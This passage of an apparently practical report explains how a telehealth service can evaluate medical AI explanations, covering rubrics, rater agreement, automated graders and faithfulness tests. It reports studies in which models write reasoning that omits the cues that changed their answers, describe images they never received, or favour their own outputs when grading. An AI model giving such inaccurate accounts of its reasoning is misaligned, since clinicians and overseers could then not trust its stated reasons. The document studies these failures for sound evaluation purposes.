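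This tolerance does not carry over easily to choosing between A and B. The researchers picked only cases in which the prediction was correct, but a practitioner looking at a new mole does not know whether the prediction is correct. An alert also sends someone to the bedside whatever its reason, whereas different reasons for a diagnosis can call for different actions. If one method highlights the notch in the mole and the other highlights the ruler, the practitioner has reason to doubt the diagnosis itself.

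The clinicians also tended to judge explanations by comparing them with their own opinions. A senior neonatal doctor preferred one method's list because "it fits with my ground truth". Users who judge this way are unlikely to ask for faithfulness, so the service itself has to make it a requirement.

### A record for later

Some clinicians read an explanation with a possible complaint in mind. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, showed ten physicians a mock-up of a patient record with an AI drug recommendation and asked what mistakes the computer and its users might make. The physicians expected the software to miss whatever the record leaves out, such as findings from a physical examination or a patient's social problems. They also expected errors from mistyped data and from guidelines that had changed since the developers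 trained the system, and they worried that busy doctors would default to the system's answer.

Research that Mansi and Riedl review suggests that physicians misjudge their legal risk but act on what they perceive, for example by ordering extra tests or referring more patients. An explanation that leaves practitioners feeling exposed could therefore increase referrals without improving any diagnosis. Three of the 20 professionals whom Cooper and colleagues interviewed worried about the consequences of rejecting the software's recommendation. Two thought a documented rationale would help them justify a decision.

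Whatever the law requires, the explanation should list the information the assistant did not have, which matters even more to a remote reviewer who cannot examine the patient. The system should also store exactly what the clinician saw, because a newer version of the software might explain the same mole differently a year later.

### What patients ask

Evidence from patients is thinner, and some of it comes from people standing in for them. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a scenario study that compared physicians with patient proxies. Both groups valued explanations that set out causes and mechanisms, but the proxies were significantly more satisfied than the physicians with counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the outcome. *Imaginative Thought* gives the hypothetical example of a bank customer who learns that a loan would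 have been approved if it had been $2,000 smaller. For the forearm mole, the equivalent would be "with a smooth border and a single colour, the answer would have been nevus".

The difference may come partly from expertise. A cardiologist notices an absurd sodium level that a layperson has no reason to question. A counterfactual is also less useful to a patient than to a bank customer, because the customer can ask for a smaller loan but the woman with the mole cannot smooth its border. She can still use the comparison to understand the answer, but the wording should make clear that a mole does not become safe if it later looks more even.

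Most current methods do not answer the questions that patients are likely to have. Heat maps and weighted factors show what influenced the classifier, but the woman with the mole probably wants to know whether she has cancer, how sure anyone is, what else it could be and what she should do this week. Even a better heat map would not tell her what to do. Messages to patients need their own requirements, which a simplified copy of the clinician's screen will not meet.

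*Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* describes patients who had short consultations and used AI to put their doctor's brief or technical reasoning into plainer language. Many also trusted their doctor more when the AI agreed. One patient with stomach pain suspected a virus, but the doctor and the AI both attributed the pain to recent meals. Their agreement made the patient more willing to accept the diagnosis, but it did not show that the diagnosis was correct.

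A service can also test directly whether its language is plain. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, 54 participants compared AI-written explanations of medical notes with the originals and preferred the AI version in 70% of 270 responses. They also answered 11 factual questions about the content, and 98.1% of their answers were correct. This comprehension test is worth copying with harder questions, since scores that close to perfect could not separate A's messages from B's. It would take an experiment to find out whether messages that patients understand also lead them to better decisions.

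### Preference is not benefit

Physicians can value explanations highly and still accept wrong diagnoses that come with them. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The physicians rated a box drawn around the abnormality, combined with a written report, above the other formats for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. Yet half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses across the explanation methods tested. This does not prove that the explanations caused the misplaced trust, because that would take a comparison with physicians who saw the same wrong diagnoses without explanations.

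The interviews also had small samples, which can reveal needs but are poor at measuring how common they are. If one clinician in five has a particular need and would mention it, 15 interviews have a 96% chance of turning it up at least once, and five interviews have a 67% chance. Treated as a random sample, nine out of 20 is compatible with anything from about 26% to 66% of all such professionals, and these 20 were volunteers. Cooper and colleagues counted who raised the subject of a stated rationale in an open conversation, so their count does not show that the other 11 rejected one.

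The studies' settings were also artificial. Wu and colleagues used fixed risk levels instead of ones calculated by a live model, and Haas and colleagues showed one example of each explanation. The service can take its list of needs from studies like these, add any that its own practitioners and patients raise, and decide which matter most after seeing how meeting each one affects performance.

### Needs, requirements and tests

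| Need | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me why not the dangerous alternative" | Names the most serious plausible alternative and the finding against it, without a tap | A dermatologist checks the alternative and the finding in 60 cases that the assistant labelled harmless |
| "Tell me why you disagree with me" | Gives a finding that favours the assistant's answer over the clinician's | Clinicians record their own diagnosis first; count how often the explanation addresses it when the two differ |
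| "Show me what counts against your answer" | Lists contrary findings beside supporting ones | Use cases with a known contrary finding and count how often it appears |
| "Give me something to act on" | States a next step that this reader can take | Readers write down what they would do; a specialist judges whether it is appropriate |
| "Tell me how old this is" | Dates every fact taken from the record | Plant outdated facts in test records and check that their dates appear |
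| "Tell me what you didn't know" | Lists important missing information | Delete the patient's answer about growth and check that the explanation reports the gap |
| "Don't suggest the impossible" | Limits counterfactuals to realistic values and labels them as comparisons | Clinicians check the values; readers say what the display means, and any who take it for treatment advice count as failures |
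| "Show me what the answer rests on" | Takes its factors from the model that made the diagnosis, with no substitutions | Change a listed factor in the input and see whether the answer or its score moves |
| "Don't slow me down" | Puts the main reason in one line, with details on request | Time practitioners on the same 20 cases with each product |
| "Tell me in words I know" (patient) | States the likely diagnosis, how sure it is and what to do next in plain language | Patients answer factual questions and describe the next step in their own words |
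| "Let me show later what I saw" | Stores the explanation, its date and the software version | Retrieve an explanation from before an update and compare it with a saved screenshot |

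## Scoring the medical content of explanations

The tests in that table check only particular parts of an explanation, such as the finding against melanoma, so the rest of its medical content can still be wrong. People with medical knowledge have to judge all of it by comparing the explanation with the patient it describes. They also need a shared method. Otherwise, if a strict rater happened to score most of A's explanations, B's would look better.

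A rubric, which is a written list of criteria with a scale for each, provides that method. Rubric scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

### Right answers with flawed reasons

In *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave an early OpenAI model that accepts images 207 questions from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model answered 81.6% correctly and physicians working without reference material answered 77.8% correctly, a difference that could be due to chance. The model also had to explain its reasoning in three parts: what the image showed, the relevant medical knowledge, and the steps from these to an answer. Nine physicians from different specialties then labelled each part correct, partially correct or incorrect, with the journal's own explanation for reference.

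The physicians found flaws in the model's explanations for 35.5% of its correct answers, about 60 of 169. Most of the flaws were in the image description, which they faulted in 27.2% of correct answers. They faulted the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case, the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two lesions photographed from different angles came from the same disease.

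Only one physician judged each question. When additional physicians rejudged 34 of the questions, they agreed least about image descriptions, the part with the most flaws, so the 35.5% is approximate. Physicians who answered more of the quiz questions correctly tended to find more flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across the nine specialties. A service that uses inexperienced raters may therefore overrate the explanations.

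Newer models score higher but have some of the same problems. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 answered 80.9% of questions from the same quiz correctly with the images and 67.6% without them. On a subset of 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image, GPT-5 still got 37.7% right with no image, where guessing would give 20%. They also found correct answers with explanations that described images the model had never received.

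Accuracy can reward the worse reasoning, as an example from mammography shows. On BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting mammograms, 0 means that the patient needs more imaging and 1 means a normal result. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which two models were given a scan whose correct category was 0. InternVL answered 0, but its rationale described the scan as normal. MedGemma's rationale also described it as normal, and its answer of 1 was wrong but consistent with that reading. Only InternVL's answer counted as accurate. The reverse pattern, a wrong answer with a rationale that pointed to the right one, made up less than 5% of cases for every model and task.

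### What the existing rubrics score

Medical educators had rubrics for reasoning long before there was a need to score software. The best known, R-IDEA, revises an earlier tool for grading trainee doctors' hospital admission notes. Developers of language models have since written their own, including HealthBench from OpenAI and MedR-Bench, which draws on published case reports. *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) introduced a rubric to distinguish fluent writing from sound medicine. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) presents the newest, which has seven domains and was assembled from the others.

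| Instrument | What raters score | Original purpose | Drawback for comparing A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-IDEA | Summary of the case (0–4), differential diagnosis (0–2), explanation linking findings to diagnosis (0–2), alternatives (0–2) | Feedback on trainees' admission notes | No score for how well the text conveys uncertainty |
| CLExEval | Diagnostic precision, differential reasoning, use of evidence, depth of justification, completeness without overload, clinical soundness, communication (each 0–1) | Language models' reasoning about rare diseases | Good writing earns points |
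| HealthBench | Criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation, with points added or subtracted | Health conversations with a chatbot | Scores the whole answer, with no separate score for the reasoning |
| MedR-Bench | Whether the reasoning steps are efficient, factual and complete | Models' reasoning on 1,453 published cases | Needs reference reasoning for every case |
| Proposed rubric of 2026 | Factual accuracy, reasoning process, diagnosis, timing of events, uncertainty, safety, communication (each 1–5) | Free-text answers from language models | Nobody has yet measured whether raters agree |

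None of these instruments suits explanations about moles in a telehealth app without changes. Jiang and colleagues also concluded, in an earlier review of such instruments, that no single one covers clinical reasoning, and they advised evaluators to use each only for what it measures. R-IDEA, for example, measures how well someone documents their reasoning. Trained raters agreed closely when using it on admission notes, with an intraclass correlation of 0.84 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.53 to 0.64 for the tool it replaced. That reliability may not carry over to paragraphs written by a language model, because they almost always have the form of good reasoning.

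The review's most useful advice for a buyer is to score correctness and completeness separately. Suppose the service lists five items that an explanation of the forearm mole should contain: asymmetry, the notch, more than one colour, a diameter over six millimetres, and a note that nobody has asked whether the mole has grown. A rationale mentions the first three and wrongly adds ulceration. Three of its four statements are true, so correctness is 75%. It covers three of the five items, so completeness is 60%. A combined grade of "fairly good" would hide both the invented ulcer and the missing note about growth.

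Scoring explanations only for completeness can be misleading. The review describes a test of long expert-level texts, including medical ones, in which models covered more than two-thirds of the checklist items on average, but the best model scored 33.4 out of 100 overall. Coverage was only weakly related to accuracy.

Some errors should fail an explanation whatever else it gets right. In their proposed rubric, Jiang and colleagues use a separate flag for safety-critical errors, which case authors define before anyone sees a model's answer. A high total score cannot cancel the flag. For the telehealth service, an explanation might be flagged for reassuring the patient about a lesion when the key requires a referral.

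### From a list of criteria to a set of scores

Graders can apply yes-or-no items more consistently than a scale from "poor" to "excellent". One study in the review found that breaking broad judgments into yes-or-no questions raised agreement among twelve automated graders by 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. That was raw agreement, which tends to overstate consistency because it includes agreement by chance, but yes-or-no questions are sensible for human graders too. "Does every finding in the explanation appear in the photograph?" leaves less room for personal judgment than "Rate the clinical quality from 1 to 5".

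The service then needs a key for each case, and who writes it matters. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians and a language model each wrote rubrics for the same cases, and the researchers used them to rank the same ten outputs. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The median tau between rankings from two clinicians' rubrics was 0.38 to 0.57, depending on the experiment. Between rankings from a clinician's rubric and the model's, it was 0.34 to 0.46, which was lower than between clinicians in the first four experiments and as high or higher in the last three. A model can therefore draft keys, but even two clinicians will write noticeably different ones. It is better for two dermatologists to settle their differences on the key before scoring.

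In the accuracy test, at least one assistant was wrong on 34 of the 200 lesions. A persuasive explanation could do the most harm in these cases, but a random sample of 100 would include only about 17 of them. The service can instead score all 34 and a random 66 of the other 166. To estimate the average for all 200, it gives each of the 66 a weight of about 2.5 (166/66).

Raters can tell the products apart even without the vendors' names, because A writes prose and B displays factors and a heat map. Someone who takes no part in the scoring could rewrite both explanations as plain lists of statements, such as "the border has a notch", and leave the heat map for a separate check. This removes the layout and fluency from the scoring, but the service will need the original explanations when it tests how readers respond. Raters should also see the explanations in random order, with A's and B's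 for the same mole well apart.

Raters should score most items without knowing the biopsy result. They can check most statements against the photograph alone, and knowing the result might make them more lenient toward explanations that led to the right diagnosis. They should also judge the list of alternative diagnoses by what anyone could have known from the photograph and history. An explanation shouldn't lose marks for listing melanoma first if that was a reasonable suspicion, even if the mole turned out to be dysplastic. The service can reveal the biopsy result for a final question about whether the explanation would have misled the reviewer.

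Training raters takes longer than most buyers expect. Ajmal M. and colleagues had two licensed physicians and two senior interns practise with the rubric, then score in pairs, with two people rating every output. Their ratings agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.80. They produced 5,600 scores for two models on 200 versions of 40 cases, and the team estimates that the work took 1,000 hours, including preparing the cases. A telehealth service can manage with far fewer criteria, but should still set aside about 20 cases for practice. If the raters' discussion leads to a change in the rubric's wording, they need fresh cases to test the new wording.

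### Agreement that chance can explain

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 explanations acceptable or unacceptable. Both accept 80, both reject 5, the first alone accepts 8, and the second alone accepts 7. They agree on 85 of the 100.

Most of that agreement would have happened anyway. The first rater accepts 88 and the second 87. If they had handed out those verdicts at random, they would both have accepted 0.88 × 0.87, or 76.6%, and both rejected 0.12 × 0.13, or 1.6%. That makes 78.1% by luck. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters actually filled:

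κ = (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) = 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. By common rules of thumb, 0.31 is only fair agreement. Of the 20 explanations that at least one rater rejected, both rejected only 5. The raters mostly disagreed about which explanations were bad, which matters if the scoring is meant to find them.

Kappa also depends on how common bad explanations are. If the raters had both accepted 45 and both rejected 40, with the same 8 and 7 in dispute, they would still have agreed on 85%, but kappa would be 0.70. Some researchers therefore report an adjusted kappa that does not depend on how often each verdict occurs. It is twice the agreement minus one, which gives 0.70 in both examples. This is fairer to the raters, but it hides their poor agreement on rejections in the first example. Reporting the raw agreement, kappa and the number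 of shared rejections lets a reader see both how often the raters agreed overall and how often they agreed that an explanation was bad.

Raw agreement is also higher than kappa in real studies. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians marking models' answers agreed on 80% to 89% of them, but kappa was only 0.56 to 0.66. The gap was largest for two models that rarely answered correctly, where almost any two markers would have agreed by failing most of the answers. Jiang and colleagues' review includes an audit of 21 automated graders and about half a million judgments, in which raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points.

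Agreement also varies between criteria. In *ClinicRealm*, five clinicians rated models' reasoning about which hospital patients would die. Their kappa was 0.79 for accuracy and safety but 0.26 for reasoning and completeness. An average would have misrepresented both, so the service should report kappa for each item and drop or rewrite any that raters can't agree on. A weighted kappa makes more sense for a five-point scale, because a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. The usual quadratic weights count it as one-sixteenth as serious.

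Finally, 100 explanations are too few to estimate kappa precisely. The standard approximation gives the kappa of 0.31 a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 0.63, which is wide mainly because the raters rejected so few explanations. The sample that includes all 34 errors helps here too, since it should contain more bad explanations.

The service can analyze the ratings in the same way as accuracy. Because A and B explained the same cases, it can apply McNemar's test to the passes and failures on each item, and should do so separately for right and wrong diagnoses. A high pass rate for explanations of wrong diagnoses is a warning, especially if the passes come from items about clarity. When Ajmal M. and colleagues removed the most telling clues from their cases, GPT-4o-mini's average score for diagnostic precision fell to 0.45, but its average for communication was still 0.88.

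### When almost everything scores well

A rubric, like a medical exam, can stop separating systems when most of them score highly. Braitsch and colleagues tested 32 models on blood-cancer cases in which the models had to request information one item at a time. They also scored the reasoning of the 17 models that produced full reasoning traces, using an adapted R-IDEA rubric on which 6 out of 10 marks high-quality reasoning. Across 1,008 ratings, the mean was 8.22, and 91.1% reached the threshold. Yet the average accuracy of all 32 models was only 56.3%.

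Models with better reasoning scores tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.56, but with only 17 models the true value could be anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.82. GPT-OSS 120B scored 8.90 for reasoning and 56.4% for accuracy. That accuracy is below the median but almost exactly the average for all 32 models, so its answers were not especially poor. Still, a buyer could not have predicted the model's accuracy from its reasoning score.

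There are several reasons to treat these ratings with caution. Claude Opus 4.6 gave all of them, and one researcher checked a random 50. Two of the three highest-scoring models were Claude models, which may reflect their quality or bias in the grader. The grader scored the models' working rather than explanations written for clinicians. Each score covered one stage of the case, so a model that failed to request a decisive genetic test could still score well for its reasoning about the results it had.

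The parts of the score were more informative than the total. Models earned 90.8% of the available points for explanation and 89.0% for the differential diagnosis, but only 77.5% for considering alternatives and 76.9% for summarising the case. The service could likewise count only the items that some explanations fail, use harder cases, or raise the standard for full marks. General ratings from clinicians are unlikely to help. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, three radiologists gave a model's explanations of report errors an average of 4.57 out of 5, which leaves little room for a better system to score higher.

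### Automated graders

Clinicians can score a few hundred explanations once, but hardly after every software update. An automated grader is a language model that scores each explanation using the case, the rubric and the key. It is cheap and fatigue does not affect its scores, but its errors may favour one vendor.

Ajmal M. and colleagues tested four graders on 142 outputs that their human experts had scored as failures on at least one criterion. All four graders had the correct diagnosis in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini passed 47.9% of the failures, and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a model specialised in medicine, passed all 138 for which it returned a valid score. GPT-4o-mini was fairly good at detecting wrong diagnoses, passing 15.5% of them, but it passed 97.0% of the failures in differential reasoning. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do much better. The test is still the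 right one to run because it measures how often a grader passes outputs that clinicians have rejected.

Other results are more encouraging. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* gave the grader expert-written reasons to compare with, and its verdicts matched expert judgment with an F1 score of 0.84. (F1 combines the share of the grader's passes that were deserved with the share of deserving answers it passed.) One of its mistakes was to credit an idea that the model had considered and then rejected. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of several graders scored reasoning more like the expert panels (correlation 0.66) than a second human panel did (0.44). The second panel rescored only 30 cases, so the comparison is loose, but it still illustrates that clinicians' scores are an imperfect standard.

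A larger model is not always a better grader. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared AI graders with two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. The paper's own small model, trained for grading, averaged 0.83 on a version of F1 that weights "met" and "not met" equally, while GPT-5.1 averaged 0.76.

A grader can also be reliable on one criterion and unreliable on another. *Beyond the Individual* (2026) reports a correlation with physicians of 0.86 on a rubric based on IDEA and 0.66 on a different one, for the same kind of notes. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which even the best of five graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends validating each criterion separately. Buyers should also ask how a vendor defines agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a grader that agreed with at least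 one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

The service can validate a grader on explanations that pairs of its clinicians have already scored. For each item, it compares the grader-clinician kappa with the kappa between clinicians. If the clinicians rejected few explanations, the service can add spoiled copies of good ones, for example by changing "notched" to "smooth" or deleting the dangerous alternative. It then counts how many of the rejected and spoiled explanations the grader passes. If the grader passes 5 out of 50, the observed rate is 10%, but the true rate could be as high as about 22%.

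Earlier research found that automated and human judges often favour longer and more fluent answers. The service can test for this by adding two true but irrelevant sentences to 30 explanations. If the scores rise, the grader is rewarding length. Graders may also prefer text written by models from their own family. In one group of cases in *CLR-voyance* (2026), GPT-5 compared its own answers with a rival's. Whenever it expressed a preference, it chose its own, against the unanimous view of two clinicians. The service should therefore find out which model writes A's rationales and pick a grader from another developer. When a grader compares two texts, their order can also affect its verdict, so the service should run each pair twice, swapping the order. Repeating the same order won't reveal the problem, because the audit in Jiang and colleagues' review found that a grader can give consistent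 verdicts and still have a severe position bias.

A grader's bias is most harmful when it affects the two products differently. Suppose clinicians would reject 20 of A's 100 explanations and 20 of B's. The grader accepts all the good ones, but it also accepts 10 of A's bad explanations, because they read well, and only 4 of B's. A then scores 90% and B 84%, and the six-point difference comes entirely from the grader's mistakes. An overall error rate would not reveal this, so the service has to calculate the rate separately for each vendor.

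### Choosing between two explanations

When most scores are near the top of the scale, a forced choice can separate systems that the scores cannot, because two explanations that both deserve a 5 may not be equally good. Suppose raters score 100 pairs of explanations from systems A and B on a scale of 1 to 5. They give both explanations the same score in 70 pairs, score A higher in 17 and score B higher in 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58). If the raters must instead pick the better explanation in every pair, and they pick B in 50 of the 70 tied pairs and keep their preferences in the other 30, B wins 63 to 37. That result would be unlikely if the two systems' explanations were equally good (p = 0.01).

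Forced choice helps only if raters see real differences in the tied pairs. If they choose at random, the extra 70 choices add only noise. Forced choice also loses its advantage when one system is plainly worse, because ordinary scores already show this and the reason for it.

*MedSonor* (2026) has a protocol worth borrowing for these comparisons. Six physicians compared answers from models that process clinical audio. The researchers hid the models' names and randomised the order of the questions and the position of the answers. All six physicians judged 18 of the same pairs so that the researchers could measure agreement, which was low. The two senior physicians agreed on 52.9% of their shared pairs, and all six agreed on only four pairs. Because the physicians could also call a tie, 52.9% is a little better than a coin toss, but a single clinician's preference is still weak evidence. The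 service needs many pairs and several raters. The work is quick, at least on *MedArena* (2026), a website where clinicians compare models' answers to medical questions. They spent a median of 55 seconds and an average of 2.5 minutes on each pair.

Clinicians' preferences are also a weak guide to safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 blinded choices by more than 736 clinicians, who also scored the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, received a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. The least preferred, GPT-4o, failed in 15.7%, while DeepSeek-Chat, third in preference, failed in 5.0%. These rates don't rank the models by how dangerous they are, because the models were not all tested on the same cases and only some had to read heart tracings. But a buyer could not have inferred the failure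 rates from the preferences.

Part of the reason is that clinicians respond to presentation. Length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of their choices than the clinicians' own ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did. Elhassan and colleagues propose correcting for this by reversing a clinician's choice in the analysis when the clinician prefers the answer they scored as less safe or less accurate.

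For A and B, a simpler rule is to apply the rubric first and use forced choice only when both explanations pass every safety item. Raters should be asked "Which gives better medical grounds for deciding whether to refer this patient?" so that they focus on the content, since "Which do you prefer?" may lead them to choose A for its prose. They should choose from the plain lists of statements, and a second group can choose between the original screens. If B wins on the lists and A wins on the screens, A's advantage lies in its presentation.

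## Testing whether an explanation reflects how the system reached its answer

A dermatologist cannot tell from a rationale that cites the notch in the forearm mole whether the classifier responded to the notch or to the ruler in the photograph, because the wording is the same in either case. To find out, someone has to change the photograph and run the assistant again.

In every faithfulness test, the evaluator changes something and compares what the system does with what its explanation would lead a reader to expect. Most of the tests for written rationales began with chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning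 did not mention them. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited the reasoning to see whether the answers depended on it. Three studies from 2026 apply these ideas to medical questions.

### Change a clinical fact

The evaluator runs a case and records the answer, its score and the rationale, then changes one fact that should matter, such as "the mole has doubled in size since spring" to "the mole has not changed in ten years", and runs the case again. If the system treated growth as evidence of melanoma, the score should fall and the new rationale should stop citing growth.

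If the answer changes but the rationale never mentions growth, the rationale has omitted the fact that changed the answer. If only the rationale changes, the system may be behaving sensibly, since a mole with a notch and two colours is suspicious whether or not it has grown. A worse possibility with Assistant A is that the separate model that writes its rationale received the new history but the classifier did not.

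Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, who are not the team behind the skin assistant described earlier, ran this test on a large scale. They gave 14 language models 200 questions from each of four medical question sets and applied 30 kinds of edit, which produced about 364,000 responses. Seventeen kinds altered the model's written reasoning and 13 altered the question. The question edits included swapping "mild" and "severe", turning "reports" into "does not report", and changing the patient's age or sex. Their main measure is the Chain-Decoupling Rate:

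CDR = P(the reasoning does not take up the edit and the answer does not change)

They calculated it from 10,615 altered questions, using the 11 models whose reasoning text they had. The results fall into four groups:

| | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning takes up the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning does not take it up | 72.9% (the CDR) | 16.6% |

In one example, researchers changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in a question about which drug prevents it. The reasoning from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was still about the acute form, and its answer was the same drug as before.

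The 72.9% rate overstates the problem if readers take it as the share of unfaithful rationales. Two clinicians checked 197 altered questions and found that for 98.5% of them, the edit did not clearly make a different answer correct. An unchanged answer was therefore usually acceptable, and the rate depends mostly on whether the reasoning mentioned the edit. A short rationale can reasonably leave out a patient's age when age does not affect the answer. When the researchers had another model judge whether the reasoning used the new fact in any wording, the rate was 74.3%, so paraphrasing does not explain the result. Neither method can distinguish facts the model overlooked from facts it rightly left out.

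A low CDR can also be a bad sign. Meditron-7B had the lowest, 25.6%, but only because 52.5% of its answers changed while its reasoning did not mention the edit. A buyer should ask for all four numbers. Clinicians should also review the changed answers. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of them. One judged 17.3% harmful and the other 33.3%, and they agreed on ten. In one harmful case, changing the patient's demographic details led the model to treat what looked like sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as non-urgent.

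The test is cleaner when the answer should change. In clinical trial matching, for example, a patient excluded for stated reasons should become eligible once those reasons no longer hold. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) reports an experiment that edited patient records to remove the stated reasons. Among the baseline language-model systems, the best reversed 65.0% of its rejections, and another reversed 48.9%. A clinician who audited a sample of the edits found only about 80% valid. Even if every invalid edit left the decision unchanged, that would explain only about 20 percentage points of the 35% to 51% of rejections that were not reversed. The remaining rejections rested on something that the stated reasons left out.

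Faulty edits are a general weakness of these tests. The age edit in the audit by Xu, Gao and colleagues can turn a 40-year-old smoker into a five-year-old, and a model's response to an impossible patient is weak evidence of how it responds to real ones. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) avoided invented patients in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* by pairing real records that differed in at most two features. The telehealth service could look for such pairs among its 200 lesions, or have a dermatologist approve each edit before anyone sees the model's output.

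The test should also rule out chance, because a language model can give different answers to an identical case. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 responses to each version of a prompt. It counted an edit as changing a behaviour only if the behaviour's frequency shifted by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was 15 points or less. Thirty runs per case may be too many for a buyer, but ten runs each of the original and edited versions would catch the worst instability. The service should also test harmless rewordings. If "the mole is on her forearm" and "she has a mole on her forearm" produce different diagnoses, a change after a clinical edit is very weak evidence that the clinical detail mattered.

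### Remove a reason

If a rationale gives a reason for the answer, removing that reason from either the case information or the rationale itself should sometimes change the answer.

Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depended on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer, and in another test they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model multiplied 30% by 20%, got 6%, and chose the nearest wrong option instead of the correct 7.2%. Its answer here depended on the written steps. Across eight sets of questions, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems and less than 10% of the time on school-level science, much of which the model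 could answer without written reasoning.

Results on medical exam questions were more like those on the science questions. When Xu, Gao and colleagues cut, deleted, reordered or altered reasoning steps, the median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero, and 11 models stayed within 1.6 points of their original scores. Asking nine of the models to answer without reasoning also made little difference, with a median gap of 0.4 points in favour of answering directly. The researchers call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer, and note that this is a weaker claim than calling it unfaithful. A dermatologist who recognises a melanoma at a glance and then lists its features may still have correctly described what made it recognisable.

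This test is unnecessary for Assistant A because its classifier makes the diagnosis before the other model writes the rationale, so the rationale cannot have influenced the diagnosis. Evaluators can instead test whether the features cited in the rationale mattered by removing them from the case and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, did this with six language models and 150 questions from MedQA, the collection of US licensing questions. Each model answered and named up to five clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers removed each concept from the question in turn and asked again. Their Causal Faithfulness Score is a simple fraction:

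CFS = (cited concepts whose removal changes the answer) / (all cited concepts)

A model scores 0.60 if it cites five concepts and three of them change its answer when removed individually. The average score was 0.233, so fewer than one in four cited concepts changed the answer when removed alone.

They then compared this score with accuracy, consistency and consensus between models, which people commonly find reassuring. Correct answers had a lower average score (0.212) than incorrect ones (0.398). Models that gave the same answer every time they saw a question tended to have lower scores (a correlation of -0.466). Pairs of models chose the same answer 81.2% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. On this evidence, all three are poor signs of faithfulness.

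The conclusion is right, but the numbers support it less strongly than they appear to. A model that changes 20% of its answers when asked the same question twice would score about 0.20 even if none of its reasons mattered. Unstable answers therefore raise the score, and incorrect answers tend to be the unstable ones, so part of the pattern follows from how the score works. In the published example, two of the three concepts counted as causal, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are conclusions that do not appear in the case summary, so it is unclear what the researchers removed. The low overlap between models is also hard to interpret, because repeated runs of a single model shared only 3% to 14% of their concepts. Much of the difference may be in wording.

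One comparison that matters to buyers holds up despite these objections. MiniMax and DeepSeek-R1 were about equally accurate (83% and 82%) and consistent (0.91 and 0.92), but their faithfulness scores were 0.13 and 0.33. Instability cannot easily explain that gap. Two systems with similar accuracy can therefore differ in how much their stated reasons affect their answers.

Another reason not to expect a score near 1 is that a good diagnosis often has more support than it needs, in which case no single deletion should overturn it. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) unintentionally give an example in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*. They asked ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer 100 MedQA questions in up to five steps, with each step quoting the words it relied on. Then they replaced one quotation at a time with the word "REDACTED" and asked again. One question describes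 a baby boy with silver hair, repeated infections and a distinctive blood smear. Removing "recurrent bacterial infections" leaves the silver hair, the smear and a later mention of "his bacterial infections", so changing the diagnosis would be a mistake.

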